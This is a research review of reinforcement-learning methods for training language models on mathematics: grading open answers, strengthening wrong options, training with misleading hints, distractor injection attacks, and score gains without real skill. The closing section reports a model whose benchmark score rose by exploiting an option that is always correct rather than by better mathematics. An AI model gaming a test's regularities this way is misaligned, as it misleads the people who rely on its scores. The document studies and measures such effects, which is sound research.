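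Open answers are harder to check than multiple-choice ones. A program can easily compare two letters, but the standard rule-based checker used by Aggarwal and colleagues did not treat −4in and −4ni as equal. When they used that checker to train a model on answers that are mathematical objects, its average score over all their tests rose only from 13.3% to 16.3%. With a small model trained as the verifier, the score fell to 9.5%, while with GPT-OSS-120B it rose to 31.8%. On DeepScaleR, where most answers are numbers, the choice of verifier changed the score by less than two points. Converting a multiple-choice question with a numerical answer to an open one therefore makes checking only slightly harder, and in the table, training on numerical answers appears to work nearly as well as training on formulas.

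Research-level questions like those in LiveMathematicianBench are much harder to convert to open-ended form. Without options, the answer to "What is the strongest conclusion?" is a whole theorem, which only a strong model or an expert could grade. The substitution-resistant questions can't be converted at all, since their right answer refers to the other options. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) instead turns open-ended tasks whose answers are too open to check into a choice between two responses, but a blind guess then earns the reward half the time.

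Guo and colleagues object that converting multiple-choice questions to open ones discards the distractors, which experts often wrote to expose particular misconceptions, and that rewriting can change a question's meaning. In their medical experiments, training with strengthened options beat three kinds of conversion on average. When the options are removed, training penalizes a misconception only if the model happens to produce it, instead of presenting it to the model every time.

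Conversion can still make use of the distractors. *FEVO* (2025), a project on financial reasoning, turns one multiple-choice question into several open ones, each built around a different option. The same could work in mathematics. The distractor 24 in the question about n² − 1 could become "For how many odd numbers n from 1 to 99 is n² − 1 divisible by 24?" The answer is 33, because divisibility fails for the 17 multiples of 3 among the 50 odd numbers. A model that treats n² − 1 as always divisible by 24 would answer 50, and a blind guess would almost never be right.

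## Do stronger wrong options make training work better?

Trainers who keep the answer options can try to improve the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues trained the same models on the same questions with different wrong options. Very weak options clearly made training worse, but the strongest were hardly better than options picked at random. A method that rewrites the options over several rounds did better, beating ordinary training by about two points. Those tests were in medicine and law, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison on hard mathematics.

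### The number of options

Guo and colleagues first varied the number of options. They split MMLU-Pro's ten-option questions into 8,004 for training and 1,413 for testing, then deleted distractors at random to make versions with two, four, six and eight options. They trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B and of Qwen2-7B on each of the five versions, including the original, and tested every copy on all five. The table shows the percentage of right answers, with Llama first and Qwen second.

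| Options in training | Test with 2 | Test with 4 | Test with 6 | Test with 8 | Test with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3 / 77.6 | 67.8 / 64.2 | 60.5 / 56.3 | 54.3 / 49.5 | 52.4 / 46.7 |
| 4 | 80.0 / 72.2 | 70.0 / 65.2 | 63.8 / 58.2 | 57.4 / 51.9 | 56.2 / 48.6 |
| 6 | 79.6 / 71.2 | 69.6 / 64.4 | 64.1 / 57.5 | 59.2 / 52.7 | 57.9 / 49.7 |
| 8 | 76.8 / 67.7 | 69.7 / 61.6 | 63.9 / 56.3 | 60.9 / 52.1 | 58.2 / 48.4 |
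| 10 | 77.0 / 68.7 | 69.8 / 63.7 | 63.3 / 57.8 | 60.2 / 53.5 | 58.6 / 50.1 |

On every test, the best Llama copy was the one trained with the same number of options as the test. For Qwen, this was true on three of the five tests. Each figure has a margin of error of two to three points, so many of the differences in the middle of the table mean little. The differences between the corners are larger. Training Qwen on two options instead of ten raised its two-option score by nine points and lowered its ten-option score by more than three.

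Guo and colleagues suggest that the models overfit to the number of choices they were trained on. They found one sign of this when they rearranged the ten-option test so that each letter from A to J was correct equally often. Models trained on two options still chose A and B too often, while models trained on ten spread their choices almost evenly.

Gains from training on one question format may carry over only slightly to another. Training a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, on two options raised its two-option score from 81.9% to 86.1%, but its ten-option score only from 62.6% to 62.9%. Training on ten options raised both scores, to 83.8% and 67.9%. If the two-option training had mainly taught the model the subject matter, its ten-option score should have risen more.

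Trainers can reduce the mismatch by adding options. When the models expanded two-option questions to ten with distractors they wrote themselves, Llama's ten-option score rose from 52.4% to 56.1% and Qwen's from 46.7% to 50.7%. This matched the original ten options for Qwen but not for Llama. Distractors from much larger models gave almost the same results. Training on a mixture of all five formats came close to the best single format on average, so it is reasonable when the test format is unknown.

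### Keeping only one distractor

Guo and colleagues tested the strength of distractors separately from their number by cutting each question down to the right answer and one distractor. They first had a reference model answer the ten-option version eight times, and measured each distractor's strength as its share of the wrong answers. They then kept the strongest distractor, the weakest or a random one. They evaluated all the trained models on the ten-option test.

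| Distractor kept in training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest for the model itself | 39.87 | 49.36 |
| Random | 46.66 | 52.44 |
| Strongest for the model itself | 46.98 | 53.22 |
| Strongest for the other model in the table | 46.94 | 52.25 |
| Strongest for DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.41 | 51.13 |

Guo and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the strength of the wrong options is critical. Training with the weakest distractor instead of a random one lowered Qwen's score by 6.8 points and Llama's by 3.1 points. Training with the strongest raised their scores by only 0.3 and 0.8 points, or about 5 and 11 more right answers out of 1,413, which could easily be chance.

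The training records suggest why weak distractors are harmful. The share of questions that the models got right on every attempt rose quickly, and these questions produce no update. Responses also became shorter, so the models may have learned to skip the reasoning.

The reason random distractors did so well is less clear. Eight attempts can't cover nine distractors, so the "weakest" was always one the model had never picked. A random choice sometimes picks a tempting distractor, and the model may keep learning even if only a minority of questions have one. The two-option format also limits how much a strong distractor can help, since a blind guess still earns the reward half the time. Even with the strongest distractors, two-option training remained about three points behind ten-option training for Qwen and five behind for Llama.

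### Rewriting the options

Choosing among existing distractors can't help if all of them are weak. Guo and colleagues therefore developed Iterative Distractor Curation (IDC), which replaces weak options before training starts:

1. **Estimate strength.** The model answers the question several times. The program keeps the distractors that the model picked at least once.
2. **Fill the gaps.** A generator model writes a new distractor for each missing one. The model answers again, and the program keeps the new distractors that it picks.
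3. **Replace the weakest.** Once the set is full, the generator writes a candidate to replace the weakest distractor. The candidate stays only if it is stronger.
4. **Check for equivalence.** A model compares the new distractors with the right answer, and the program rejects any that mean the same thing.

The program fills in or replaces distractors for seven rounds, applying the equivalence check throughout. It then picks the version with the most distractors that fooled the model, breaking ties by the lowest pass rate. If there are still too few distractors, it restores some of the original options.

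Suppose the question about multiples of 6 or 15 starts with the right answer, 199, and the wrong options 232, 3 and 5000. With eight attempts per round, the process might go like this:

| Step | Wrong options shown | Times picked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 232, 3, 5000 | 3, 0, 0 | Keep 232 |
| Fill | 232, 221, 40 | 2, 2, 0 | Keep 221 |
| Fill | 232, 221, 166 | 3, 2, 1 | Keep 166, so the set is full |
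| Replace | 232, 221, 198 | 2, 2, 0 | Reject 198 and keep 166 |

The program would choose 232, 221 and 166, which all fooled the model and together left it with only two right answers out of eight.

For about 10,000 medical questions, the seven rounds took roughly an hour and a half, compared with 18 to 20 hours for the training itself.

### How much the rewriting helped

Guo and colleagues used IDC on the four-option questions of MedQA, trained both models on the results and tested them on five medical benchmarks. They also tried three ways of converting the questions to open-ended ones. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

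| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.39 | 48.63 |
| Original options | 40.89 | 49.45 |
| Best conversion to open questions | 40.89 | 50.91 |
| IDC | 42.62 | 51.90 |

The paper's headline gains from IDC, 3.23 points for Qwen and 3.27 for Llama, are relative to no training. The effect of better distractors is the gain over ordinary training on the original options, which is 1.73 points for Qwen and 2.45 for Llama.

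When a trained model is compared with an untrained one, part of the measured gain can also come from a change in how the model writes its answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) examined four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. With publicly available grading code, the trained models scored an average of 22.5 points higher on multiple-choice tests in other subjects. With a grader that also recognized answers outside the expected box, the gain was only 4.0 points. For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different method, changing the grader removed almost none of the gain. Guo and colleagues started from models that could already follow instructions, so the problem is probably smaller in their comparisons. It should matter even less when both models have trained on lettered options.

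The comparison with open questions is less fair. The converted questions taught the models to answer without options, but four of the five tests have options. On the fifth, PubMedQA, Llama scored 77.6% with IDC, slightly below its 78.0% without training and 77.8% with ordinary training, while the three conversions scored between 78.3% and 78.8%. Guo and colleagues treat PubMedQA as a short-answer test and attribute this result to the change of format, though Qwen still did best with IDC there, at 74.0%. But PubMedQA is hardly an open test, because its answers are yes, no or maybe. None of the five benchmarks shows whether stronger distractors help a model avoid a mistake when it must produce the answer itself.

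Guo and colleagues repeated the training three times, and IDC's average varied by only about a quarter of a point. The baseline for these runs is supposed to be training on the original options, but its averages, 39.33% and 48.59%, nearly match those of the untrained models. The repeated runs may therefore confirm only the headline gains over the untrained models. But if training on the original options varies as little as IDC does, IDC's gains of 1.73 and 2.45 points over it are too large to be due to chance.

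On Qwen2.5-14B, IDC scored 0.8 points higher than the original options with the same generator, and up to 1.35 points higher with other generators. On law questions from MMLU-Pro, it raised the model's score from 68.3% to 71.1%, averaged over three runs. The law test had only about 100 questions, so the gain is about three more correct answers.

### Whose mistakes make the best distractors?

DeepSeek-V3.1's strongest distractors did slightly worse than random ones, perhaps because the options that mislead DeepSeek involve subtleties that a 7-billion-parameter model doesn't register. In the one-distractor experiment, both models did best with the distractors they were themselves most likely to choose, although Qwen scored only 0.04 points higher with its own than with Llama's.

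The IDC experiments suggest that developers don't need a stronger model to write the wrong options, because a model's own mistakes work well enough, though not always best. Llama did best with its own distractors, averaging 52.5%, against 51.9% with those from each of the larger models. Qwen2-7B averaged 42.4% with its own distractors and 42.6% with those of a 32-billion-parameter model. When each model was trained using the other's judgments of distractor strength, Qwen did worse than with its own judgments and Llama did slightly better.

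A model's mistakes also change as it learns. IDC sets the options before training, so a distractor that is strong at the start may no longer fool the model halfway through. Repeating the curation during training would be an obvious remedy, but it would take some extra computation.

### Would it work for hard mathematics?

MMLU-Pro contains mathematics questions, but Guo and colleagues give no separate results for them. Other researchers have trained models on multiple-choice mathematics without varying the strength of the wrong options, with mixed results.

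The results of Aggarwal and colleagues are discouraging, because training on option letters did worst on every test. Adding multiple-choice questions to a mixture of questions with formulas and numbers as answers also lowered the average score, from 29.9% to 28.4%. Training a separate model on each format and then averaging the weights worked better, but including the multiple-choice model still lowered the score, from 33.2% to 32.0%.

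*Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) had more success by asking for missing steps instead of final answers. GPT-5 removed several steps from olympiad solutions and wrote plausible but wrong replacements, and the model being trained had to pick the original passage. With three options, a 1.5-billion-parameter model tended to look for flaws in the wrong ones instead of working out the missing steps. With nine options, there were over 70% of tasks that it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, which makes them useful for training.

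They added these tasks, along with similar ones in programming and science, to an existing training set. Qwen3-4B's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 71.7% to 73.8%, whereas more training on the old set alone lowered it to 70.4%. The run with the new tasks was longer, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for the same computing time with and without them also gained more with them, 2.7 points compared with 0.6. The benchmarks mostly require open answers, so training on multiple-choice tasks can improve open-answer mathematics. These results don't show that the distractors caused the gains. These models had little left to learn from the old data, and any large supply of new problems at the right level might have helped.

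In *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) used answer options to make problems easier. They took 958 problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all 64 attempts, and rewrote them with four options, ten options or a partly hidden answer, such as "1_ _" for 101. The model had to write out the answer rather than a letter. After fine-tuning on correct solutions to one version, a model could solve 11.1% of the original open problems if that version had four options, 15.5% if it had ten and 18.9% if it had partly hidden answers. Training seems to transfer better from formats with harder-to-guess answers, though the model may have remembered some of the answers.

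On other problems, training with four options alone made little difference. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 79.8% on MATH500 and fell from 15.7% to 14.8% on a set of hard olympiad problems. Combining the four-option and partly hidden versions raised the scores to 82.6% and 18.4%. Chen and colleagues then trained with GRPO, moving each problem to the next format, from four options to fully open, whenever the model got at least half its attempts right. This raised Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME from 46.9% to 51.7%, but its score on the 2025 AIME fell from 41.7% to 40.3%.

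IDC would need changes for hard mathematics. To save time, it estimates the strength of wrong options by having the model pick a letter without reasoning. In medicine, that may reveal which diagnoses the model confuses, but on a hard mathematics problem it would mostly reveal which options look plausible at a glance. Those might not include the result of a tempting but mistaken calculation. Wrong answers from fully worked attempts, like those used in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, would be a better source of strong options. When a problem produced too few different wrong answers, that paper added artificial ones, such as answers that were off by one or had the wrong sign.

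Strong distractors also don't stop a model from testing the options, as it can in the question about n² − 1. In mathematics, stronger distractors could therefore leave one of the easiest shortcuts available, whereas medical questions rarely allow such a direct test.

Curation can also favour distractors that are actually correct. A model will often pick a second right answer, so the program will measure it as strong and keep it. Guo and colleagues' equivalence check caught such options for 4.4% of the medical questions, but it tests only whether an option means the same as the reference answer, so it could miss one that is correct but means something different. For example, if a question asks for a number that always divides n² − 1 when n is odd, and the reference answer is 8, the check could miss 4, which is also correct.

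Another limitation is that all three models date from 2024, and the two smaller ones could write at most 2,048 tokens (word fragments) per response. Aggarwal and colleagues let a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model write up to 90,000 tokens. A model with that much room can check its work and may avoid distractors that would mislead a model answering briefly.

If the answer is a number, trainers can get much the same effect as strengthening the wrong options by removing all the options. Stronger wrong options are more useful for questions like those in LiveMathematicianBench, where open answers are hard to grade, but they are also hardest to write for those questions.

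## Can training teach a model to ignore misleading text in a problem?

Removing a problem's answer options eliminates the distractors, but the problem can still contain misleading text. Training can teach a model to resist such text, at least in part. The most detailed evidence comes from Seirênes, Zhang and colleagues' system for training a model on problems with misleading hints. It raised scores on ordinary mathematics benchmarks by 7 to 10 points, and for one model it roughly halved the harm from distracting text on a general knowledge test. It did not help with irrelevant sentences in grade-school problems. Ordinary RLVR, which rarely includes misleading text, may make a model easier to distract, though the evidence is weak.

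### Tests with irrelevant text

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 easy problems from GSM8K and added one irrelevant sentence to each. They varied the sentence to make 58,052 versions, which form the GSM-IC benchmark. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence is about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago and doesn't change the answer, which is 24.

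The models of the time solved at most 18% of problems in every version, counting only problems they could solve in their original form. This measure is strict because one failure on any version counts against the whole problem. When the researchers drew 20 answers to each problem, at least one was correct for up to 99.7% of problems. The models could still do the arithmetic, but the extra sentence made them unreliable, which produced the mix of right and wrong attempts that GRPO needs.

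GSM-NoOp, a test from 2024, adds statements that look relevant but don't affect the answer. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, varied the number of irrelevant statements from one to fifteen. On five-step problems, the share of GPT-4.1's solutions in which every step was right fell from 26% to 2%. Final answers were less affected, perhaps partly because the arithmetic allows only five possible answers, so a random guess is right one time in five. A reward based on the final answer would fail to penalize many errors in the steps. The researchers also found that training on examples with many irrelevant statements made models more resistant to them, even on problems unlike those in training.

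Some later models are much harder to distract than others. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added text that resembled the problem but did not help solve it. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 93.0% to 90.0% for gpt-oss-120b and from 87.7% to 83.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but from 76.0% to 41.4% for DeepSeek-R1. Across their benchmarks, the more closely the added text resembled the question, the longer the models reasoned and the less accurate they were, so giving a model more room to reason does not reliably prevent these errors.

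### How Seirênes works

Seirênes gives one model two jobs, writing misleading hints and solving problems. For each training problem it goes through three steps:

1. The model attempts the problem eight times without a hint.
2. The same model, with different instructions, writes two hints that sound plausible but lead towards a wrong answer.
3. The model attempts the problem eight times with each hint. The correct answer stays the same.

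The reward for a hint is the drop in the pass rate:

reward = pass rate without the hint − pass rate with the hint

If the model solves the problem in six of eight attempts without the hint and in two of eight with it, the reward is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the model never solves the problem without the hint, the reward is 0 if it also always fails with the hint, and negative if the hint accidentally helps.

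| Pass rate without the hint | Pass rate with the hint | Reward for the hint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The reward for a hint can never exceed the model's pass rate without it, so large rewards go only to hints that make the model fail problems it usually solves. A failure on one of those problems is good evidence that the hint caused it. When the model fails a problem that it nearly always fails, the hint probably had little to do with it.

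The training program uses this reward directly to set the size of the hint writer's update, without GRPO's normalization. With only two hints per problem, normalization would give one hint +1 and the other −1 whenever their rewards differed at all. A hint that made the model fail four more of its eight attempts would then get no more weight in the update than one that only prevented a single lucky success.

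The rewards are noisy because each pass rate comes from only eight attempts. If the true pass rate is 0.75, a harmless hint will typically appear to raise or lower it by about 0.2. The hint writer can learn only because these errors average out over many problems.

GRPO trains the model on these attempts. The program compares attempts without a hint only with each other, and attempts with a hint only with others that had the same hint. In the example above, the two successful attempts with the hint differ from the six failed ones mainly in whether the model followed the hint, so the update should make the model more likely to resist it.

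The hints, which Zhang and colleagues describe as half-true, tend to begin with a valid step and then make an unjustified leap. One problem is to find all triples of positive integers a, b and c for which ab − c, bc − a and ca − b are all powers of 2. The hint suggests assuming a = b = c "by symmetry", which leads correctly to the solution (2, 2, 2), and adds that this is probably the only one. In the printed example, the model found all 16 solutions without the hint. With it, the model went beyond the symmetric case but stopped early and missed the six orderings of (2, 6, 11).

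Hints from the trained 4-billion-parameter model also misled other companies' models. Across seven benchmarks, they lowered Gemini 3 Flash's average score from 78.4% to 73.2% and GPT-5.1's from 39.6% to 35.7%. GPT-5.1 probably used little or no extended reasoning, since it scored only 43.3% on the 2024 AIME without hints, well below the trained 4B model. Zhang and colleagues did not report a comparison with harmless text of the same length, which might also have lowered the scores a little.

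### Better scores on ordinary problems

Zhang and colleagues' main test contains no hints. They trained three models with Seirênes and, on the same training budget, with DAPO, an ordinary RLVR method. The table shows average accuracy in percent on seven open-answer mathematics benchmarks, with the gain over the original model in brackets.

| Model | Before | DAPO | Seirênes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8 | 17.4 (+3.6) | 22.9 (+9.1) |
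| Qwen3-4B | 47.8 | 52.1 (+4.3) | 58.0 (+10.2) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56.7 | 60.1 (+3.4) | 63.9 (+7.2) |

Seirênes outscored DAPO on every benchmark for every model. The two newest competitions, the 2026 AIME and HMMT, took place after the release of all three models, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the gains there. DAPO may be a slightly weak baseline, though. On Qwen3-4B, another ordinary method, Dr. GRPO, reached 53.7%, which reduces Seirênes's lead from 5.9 points to 4.3.

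Seirênes also makes 24 attempts at each problem, eight without a hint and sixteen with one, while the standard DAPO setup makes eight. To check whether the extra attempts explained the gains, Zhang and colleagues gave DAPO 24 attempts per problem and ran both methods for 40 hours on identical hardware. Seirênes still scored higher on the 2025 AIME. This is only one benchmark of 30 problems, but the result makes extra computation an unlikely explanation.

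It isn't clear why training with misleading hints should help with problems that contain none. Zhang and colleagues think the hints expose faulty shortcuts in the model's reasoning that would stay hidden on problems without hints. A simpler explanation is that hints make easy problems more useful for training. If a hint lowers the pass rate from 99% to 75%, about 90% of groups of eight attempts contain both right and wrong answers, which gives the model much more to learn from.

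If the second explanation is right, other ways of making easy problems harder might work just as well, and the training might not make the model any harder to mislead. In that case, trainers could also add misleading context to the questions in an old benchmark that their model already solves, and so get more use out of it.

As training continues, hints eventually stop making many problems hard for the model. By step 206, the program had set aside 52% of its 6,853 training problems because Qwen3-4B had at some point solved each of them on every attempt, with and without hints. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this saved about a third of the computation. When they retested the model on the discarded problems without hints, it solved them in 98.9% of attempts. In a matched DAPO run, which discarded problems based only on successes without hints, the figure was 95.5%. Including hints may make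 the discard rule a better test of mastery, but so does requiring more correct answers in a row.

### Fixed hints and evolving hints

Zhang and colleagues found that Seirênes worked better on Qwen3-4B with hints that evolved during training than with hints written once beforehand, although fixed hints would make the method much simpler. They tested two sets of fixed hints, one from the untrained model itself and one from Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model. Both sets worked better than training without hints.

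A possible explanation comes from the training records, in which Zhang and colleagues counted the steps at which hints lowered the average pass rate by more than five percentage points.

| Source of the hints | Share of steps, first half of training | Share of steps, second half |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from the model itself | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| Fixed, from Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Evolving | 18.4% | 20.4% |

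The fixed hints became less effective as the model learned to resist them, while the evolving hints remained effective. The answer options that Guo and colleagues fix before training could lose their effect in the same way.

Gemini's hints were weaker than the model's own from the start, so a stronger model is no more reliable for writing hints than for writing answer options.

Evolving hints are both better matched to the model and new each time, and the comparison does not separate these two effects. A model trained on a fixed set sees the same hints repeatedly and could learn to ignore only those. Training with fresh hints from an untrained hint writer would show how much of the benefit comes from novelty alone.

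Even the evolving hints were milder on average than the worked example. At about four in five steps, they lowered the average pass rate by five points or less. The hint writer aims to lower the pass rate on a single problem from 0.75 to 0.25, but most hints evidently fall well short of that.

### Does the resistance carry over to other text?

A model could learn to resist the style of hint it was trained on without becoming more careful about other misleading text. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested Qwen3-4B on other material, along with versions of it trained with Scaf-GRPO, SAGE and InT, three methods that provide helpful guidance during training. The table's second column shows accuracy on competition problems with changed numbers or structure. The remaining columns show how much accuracy each model lost when the researchers added distracting text, so lower is better.

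| Training | Altered problems | Loss, grade-school problems | Loss, MMLU | Loss, OpenBookQA | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9 | 2.96 | 9.39 | 19.03 | 10.46 |
| Scaf-GRPO | 82.8 | 3.57 | 9.12 | 19.03 | 10.57 |
| SAGE | 86.0 | 4.34 | 7.54 | 19.62 | 10.50 |
| InT | 85.4 | 7.39 | 8.25 | 17.92 | 11.19 |
| Seirênes | 88.2 | 3.05 | 4.91 | 16.21 | 8.06 |

The result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, is the best evidence that the resistance carries over. Most of its questions aren't about mathematics, and Gemini 3 Flash generated the distracting text from instructions unrelated to those used in training. The loss still fell from 9.39 to 4.91. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it fell only from 19.03 to 16.21, so distracting text remained a serious problem.

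The rise from 83.9% to 88.2% on altered problems is less informative about misleading text, because these problems contain none. It shows that the model's improvement in mathematics holds when the wording or numbers change. SAGE, which uses helpful hints, achieved about half that gain.

On grade-school problems with irrelevant sentences, the loss was essentially unchanged, going from 2.96 to 3.05. The original model lost so little there that it had little room to improve. The model also has to handle an irrelevant sentence differently from a misleading hint, because it has to notice that it doesn't need the sentence, whereas a half-true hint is about the right subject and the model has to find the flaw in it.

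Zhang and colleagues note that all three methods with helpful guidance left the model slightly easier to distract on average, and suggest that such training may teach a model to trust any text it is given. The average loss rose by at most about 0.1 points for Scaf-GRPO and SAGE. It rose more for InT, but that increase comes entirely from the grade-school problems. On MMLU, the models trained with all three methods lost less than the original model, which doesn't fit the explanation well.

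Zhang and colleagues don't report these tests for DAPO, which would be the most important comparison. Some of the resistance could therefore come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from training with misleading hints.

### Does ordinary reinforcement learning make models easier to distract?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found signs of the opposite effect in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, which studies text in a prompt that draws a model away from its assigned task. They compared the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model before and after its RLVR stage. They report that RLVR improved accuracy on clean questions but made the model more vulnerable to distracting text. They suggest this happens because RLVR encourages a model to keep working at a problem, even one it should leave alone.

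This is weak evidence for a general claim because it comes from one pair of models and the paper's text contradicts the column headings in its results table. If the headings are right, the finding is reversed, and the version with RLVR was more resistant.

Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner but very small experiment in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* They trained copies of Qwen3-4B with GRPO, then tested them on 100 problems whose solutions had already begun with a mistaken step. The original model got 20% right, a copy trained on clean problems got 19%, and a copy trained on a mixture of clean and flawed beginnings got 24%. On ordinary problems, both trained copies scored 41%.

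Amjith and colleagues conclude that ordinary training makes models more susceptible to misleading beginnings, but the difference between 20% and 19% is one problem, and the difference between 19% and 24% is five. Chance could explain either difference. Their training was also short, with 150 steps and only two attempts per problem. At a 20% pass rate, only 32% of pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, so most pairs would have taught the model nothing.

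Even if ordinary RLVR does make models easier to distract, that wouldn't contradict the results from Seirênes, which uses the same kind of reward but different training problems. In an ordinary problem, nearly every sentence is true and most are needed, so a model isn't penalised for relying on everything in the prompt. Seirênes adds problems where following the text leads to failure, so the update favours attempts in which the model questions it.

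Zhang, Xu and colleagues' training results support this reading. They trained several models on prompts with distracting text, and the models became much more resistant to it. Nearly all of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning on good responses. Training the models to prefer good responses over distracted ones did very little by itself. The test used the same kinds of distracting text as the training, so it doesn't show whether the resistance extends to other kinds.

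The two teams also studied different problems. A Seirênes hint is about the question the model is answering, and the model has to do mathematics to resist it. Text that draws a model away from its task may contain no mathematical error, so the model has to recognize which task it is supposed to be doing. Training a model to resist one kind of text may do little to help it resist the other.

### When successes are too rare to learn from

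Rewarding right answers works only if the model sometimes gets past the misleading text. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) reports this limit with GASP, a method similar to Seirênes. As in Seirênes, one model plays both roles. It replaces a short passage of a correct solution with a plausible mistake, then has to continue from there to the right answer. Li and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had solved in all four attempts, so that a failure would reflect the planted mistake and not the difficulty of the problem.

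Models rewarded only for the final answer improved only partly, because early in training they almost never recovered from the mistake and most groups of answers had no correct one. Li and colleagues solved this by showing the model the correct and corrupted passages side by side and having it write a short repair. They then trained it to produce that repair when it saw only the corrupted passage. In another version, GPT-5 wrote the repairs.

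The table shows their results, in percent, for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K problems. In the test, GPT-5 planted the mistakes, again only in problems that Qwen3-4B solved reliably.

| Training | Recovers from a planted mistake | Corrects its own wrong solution | Accuracy on ordinary problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 2.3 | 77.2 |
| Reward for the final answer | 40.5 | 4.6 | 79.2 |
| Reward and GPT-5's repairs | 61.4 | 6.3 | 81.4 |
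| Reward and the model's own repairs | 98.2 | 9.3 | 82.9 |

The model's own repairs worked much better than GPT-5's. Li and colleagues explain that the smaller model would be unlikely to write repairs like GPT-5's, so imitating them takes larger changes to its weights and teaches it less efficiently.

Seirênes works without such repairs, probably because its hints do less damage. Qwen3-4B failed 86% of the time on problems it otherwise solved reliably when a mistake was planted in the middle of its own solution. The average hint in Seirênes lowers the model's score by only a few points, so most groups still include successes for GRPO to reinforce.

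Lee and colleagues tried to make the reward more informative in another way, by also rewarding the model for picking out the useful information in a prompt that contained distracting text. On eleven benchmarks with closely related distracting text, Qwen3-4B's average score rose from 24.6% to 31.5% with a reward for right answers alone, and to 33.4% with the extra reward.

The extra reward made no clear difference on the 2025 AIME, the only mathematics competition among the eleven. The score rose from 14.4% to 27.2% without it and to 25.5% with it. This makes sense because AIME problems have no useful document for the model to find. Neither reward raised the AIME score of the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, which started at 55.3%.

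Supervised fine-tuning on the same data lowered Qwen3-4B's AIME score to 9.3% and worsened most of the other results, whereas it produced most of the improvement in the study by Zhang, Xu and colleagues. The two studies used different data and different kinds of distracting text, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

GASP's results also show that a model can learn to resist planted mistakes and still rarely correct its own. After training, Qwen3-4B recovered from 98.2% of planted mistakes, but when shown its own wrong solution and given another try, it succeeded only 9.3% of the time. Part of the gap arises because the planted mistakes were in problems it could reliably solve, while its own mistakes were in problems it had just failed. But a model working alone has to deal with its own mistakes, and training raised Qwen3-4B's success rate on those by only seven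 percentage points.

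## Can a score rise without the skill improving?

A model that has learned to recover from planted mistakes has learned something, even if it seldom corrects its own mistakes. But a benchmark score can also rise when a model has learned no mathematics. The model may remember the answers, pick up a pattern in how the test's makers wrote the questions, or adapt to the answer format the grader expects.

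Any of these could explain why a model starts getting the question about n² − 1 right. It may have seen the question before and remember that the answer is 8. It may have learned that the second option is usually correct in that test. Or it may have worked out 8 all along, but in a sentence that the grader couldn't read, and now writes only the letter. The score rises by the same amount each time, but the gain shows up in different places:

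| What the model learned | Where the gain appears | Where it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| The answers | Questions in the training data, and close copies of them | New questions of the same difficulty |
| A regularity of the test | Questions with the regularity, including held-out ones | Questions without it, even in the same test |
| The format | Any test with that format, whatever the subject | When the grader also accepts right answers in other forms |

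Held-out questions from the same benchmark usually share its regularities and its format, so they mainly expose remembered answers.

### An option that is always right

Jin and colleagues studied a clear case of how a score can rise without the skill improving. In some LiveMathematicianBench questions, He and colleagues replaced the theorem with the option that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proven. This replacement appears in 53 of the 124 test questions and is right every time.

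A program that picked this option whenever it appeared and guessed at random otherwise would get about 53 + 71 × 0.2 = 67 questions right, or 54%, without reading any mathematics. GPT-5.6-sol, the best of the study's four models on this benchmark, scored 52.2% by answering normally.

Jin and colleagues tested written instructions that the harness adds to the prompt, without training any model's weights. To produce one set, Qwen3.5-9B attempted 35 training questions, analysed its own successes and failures, and merged the lessons into a 2,603-word document. The document had to beat a short human-written one on ten further questions, and it did, with eight right answers to three. Four models then received it unchanged and answered the 124 test questions three times in each of four harnesses.

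The table shows how the instructions changed the scores, in percentage points.

| Model | 53 questions with the option | 71 other questions | All 124 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +60.3 | −9.0 | +20.6 |
| Sonnet 5 | +6.60 | −4.93 | 0.00 |

The two changes cancel exactly in Sonnet 5's overall score, so someone who saw only that score would conclude that the instructions had no effect. With twelve attempts per question, the 6.60-point gain on the 53 questions in the first group is 42 more right answers out of 636, and the 4.93-point loss on the 71 questions in the second is 42 fewer out of 852.

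Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 11.2% to 71.5% on the questions with the recurring option but fell from 52.7% to 43.7% on the rest, so the large rise in its total score does not show that it improved at mathematics. The starting figure of 11.2% is below the 20% that guessing would give, so the model had tended to avoid the recurring option, which names no result of its own, until the instructions reversed that tendency.

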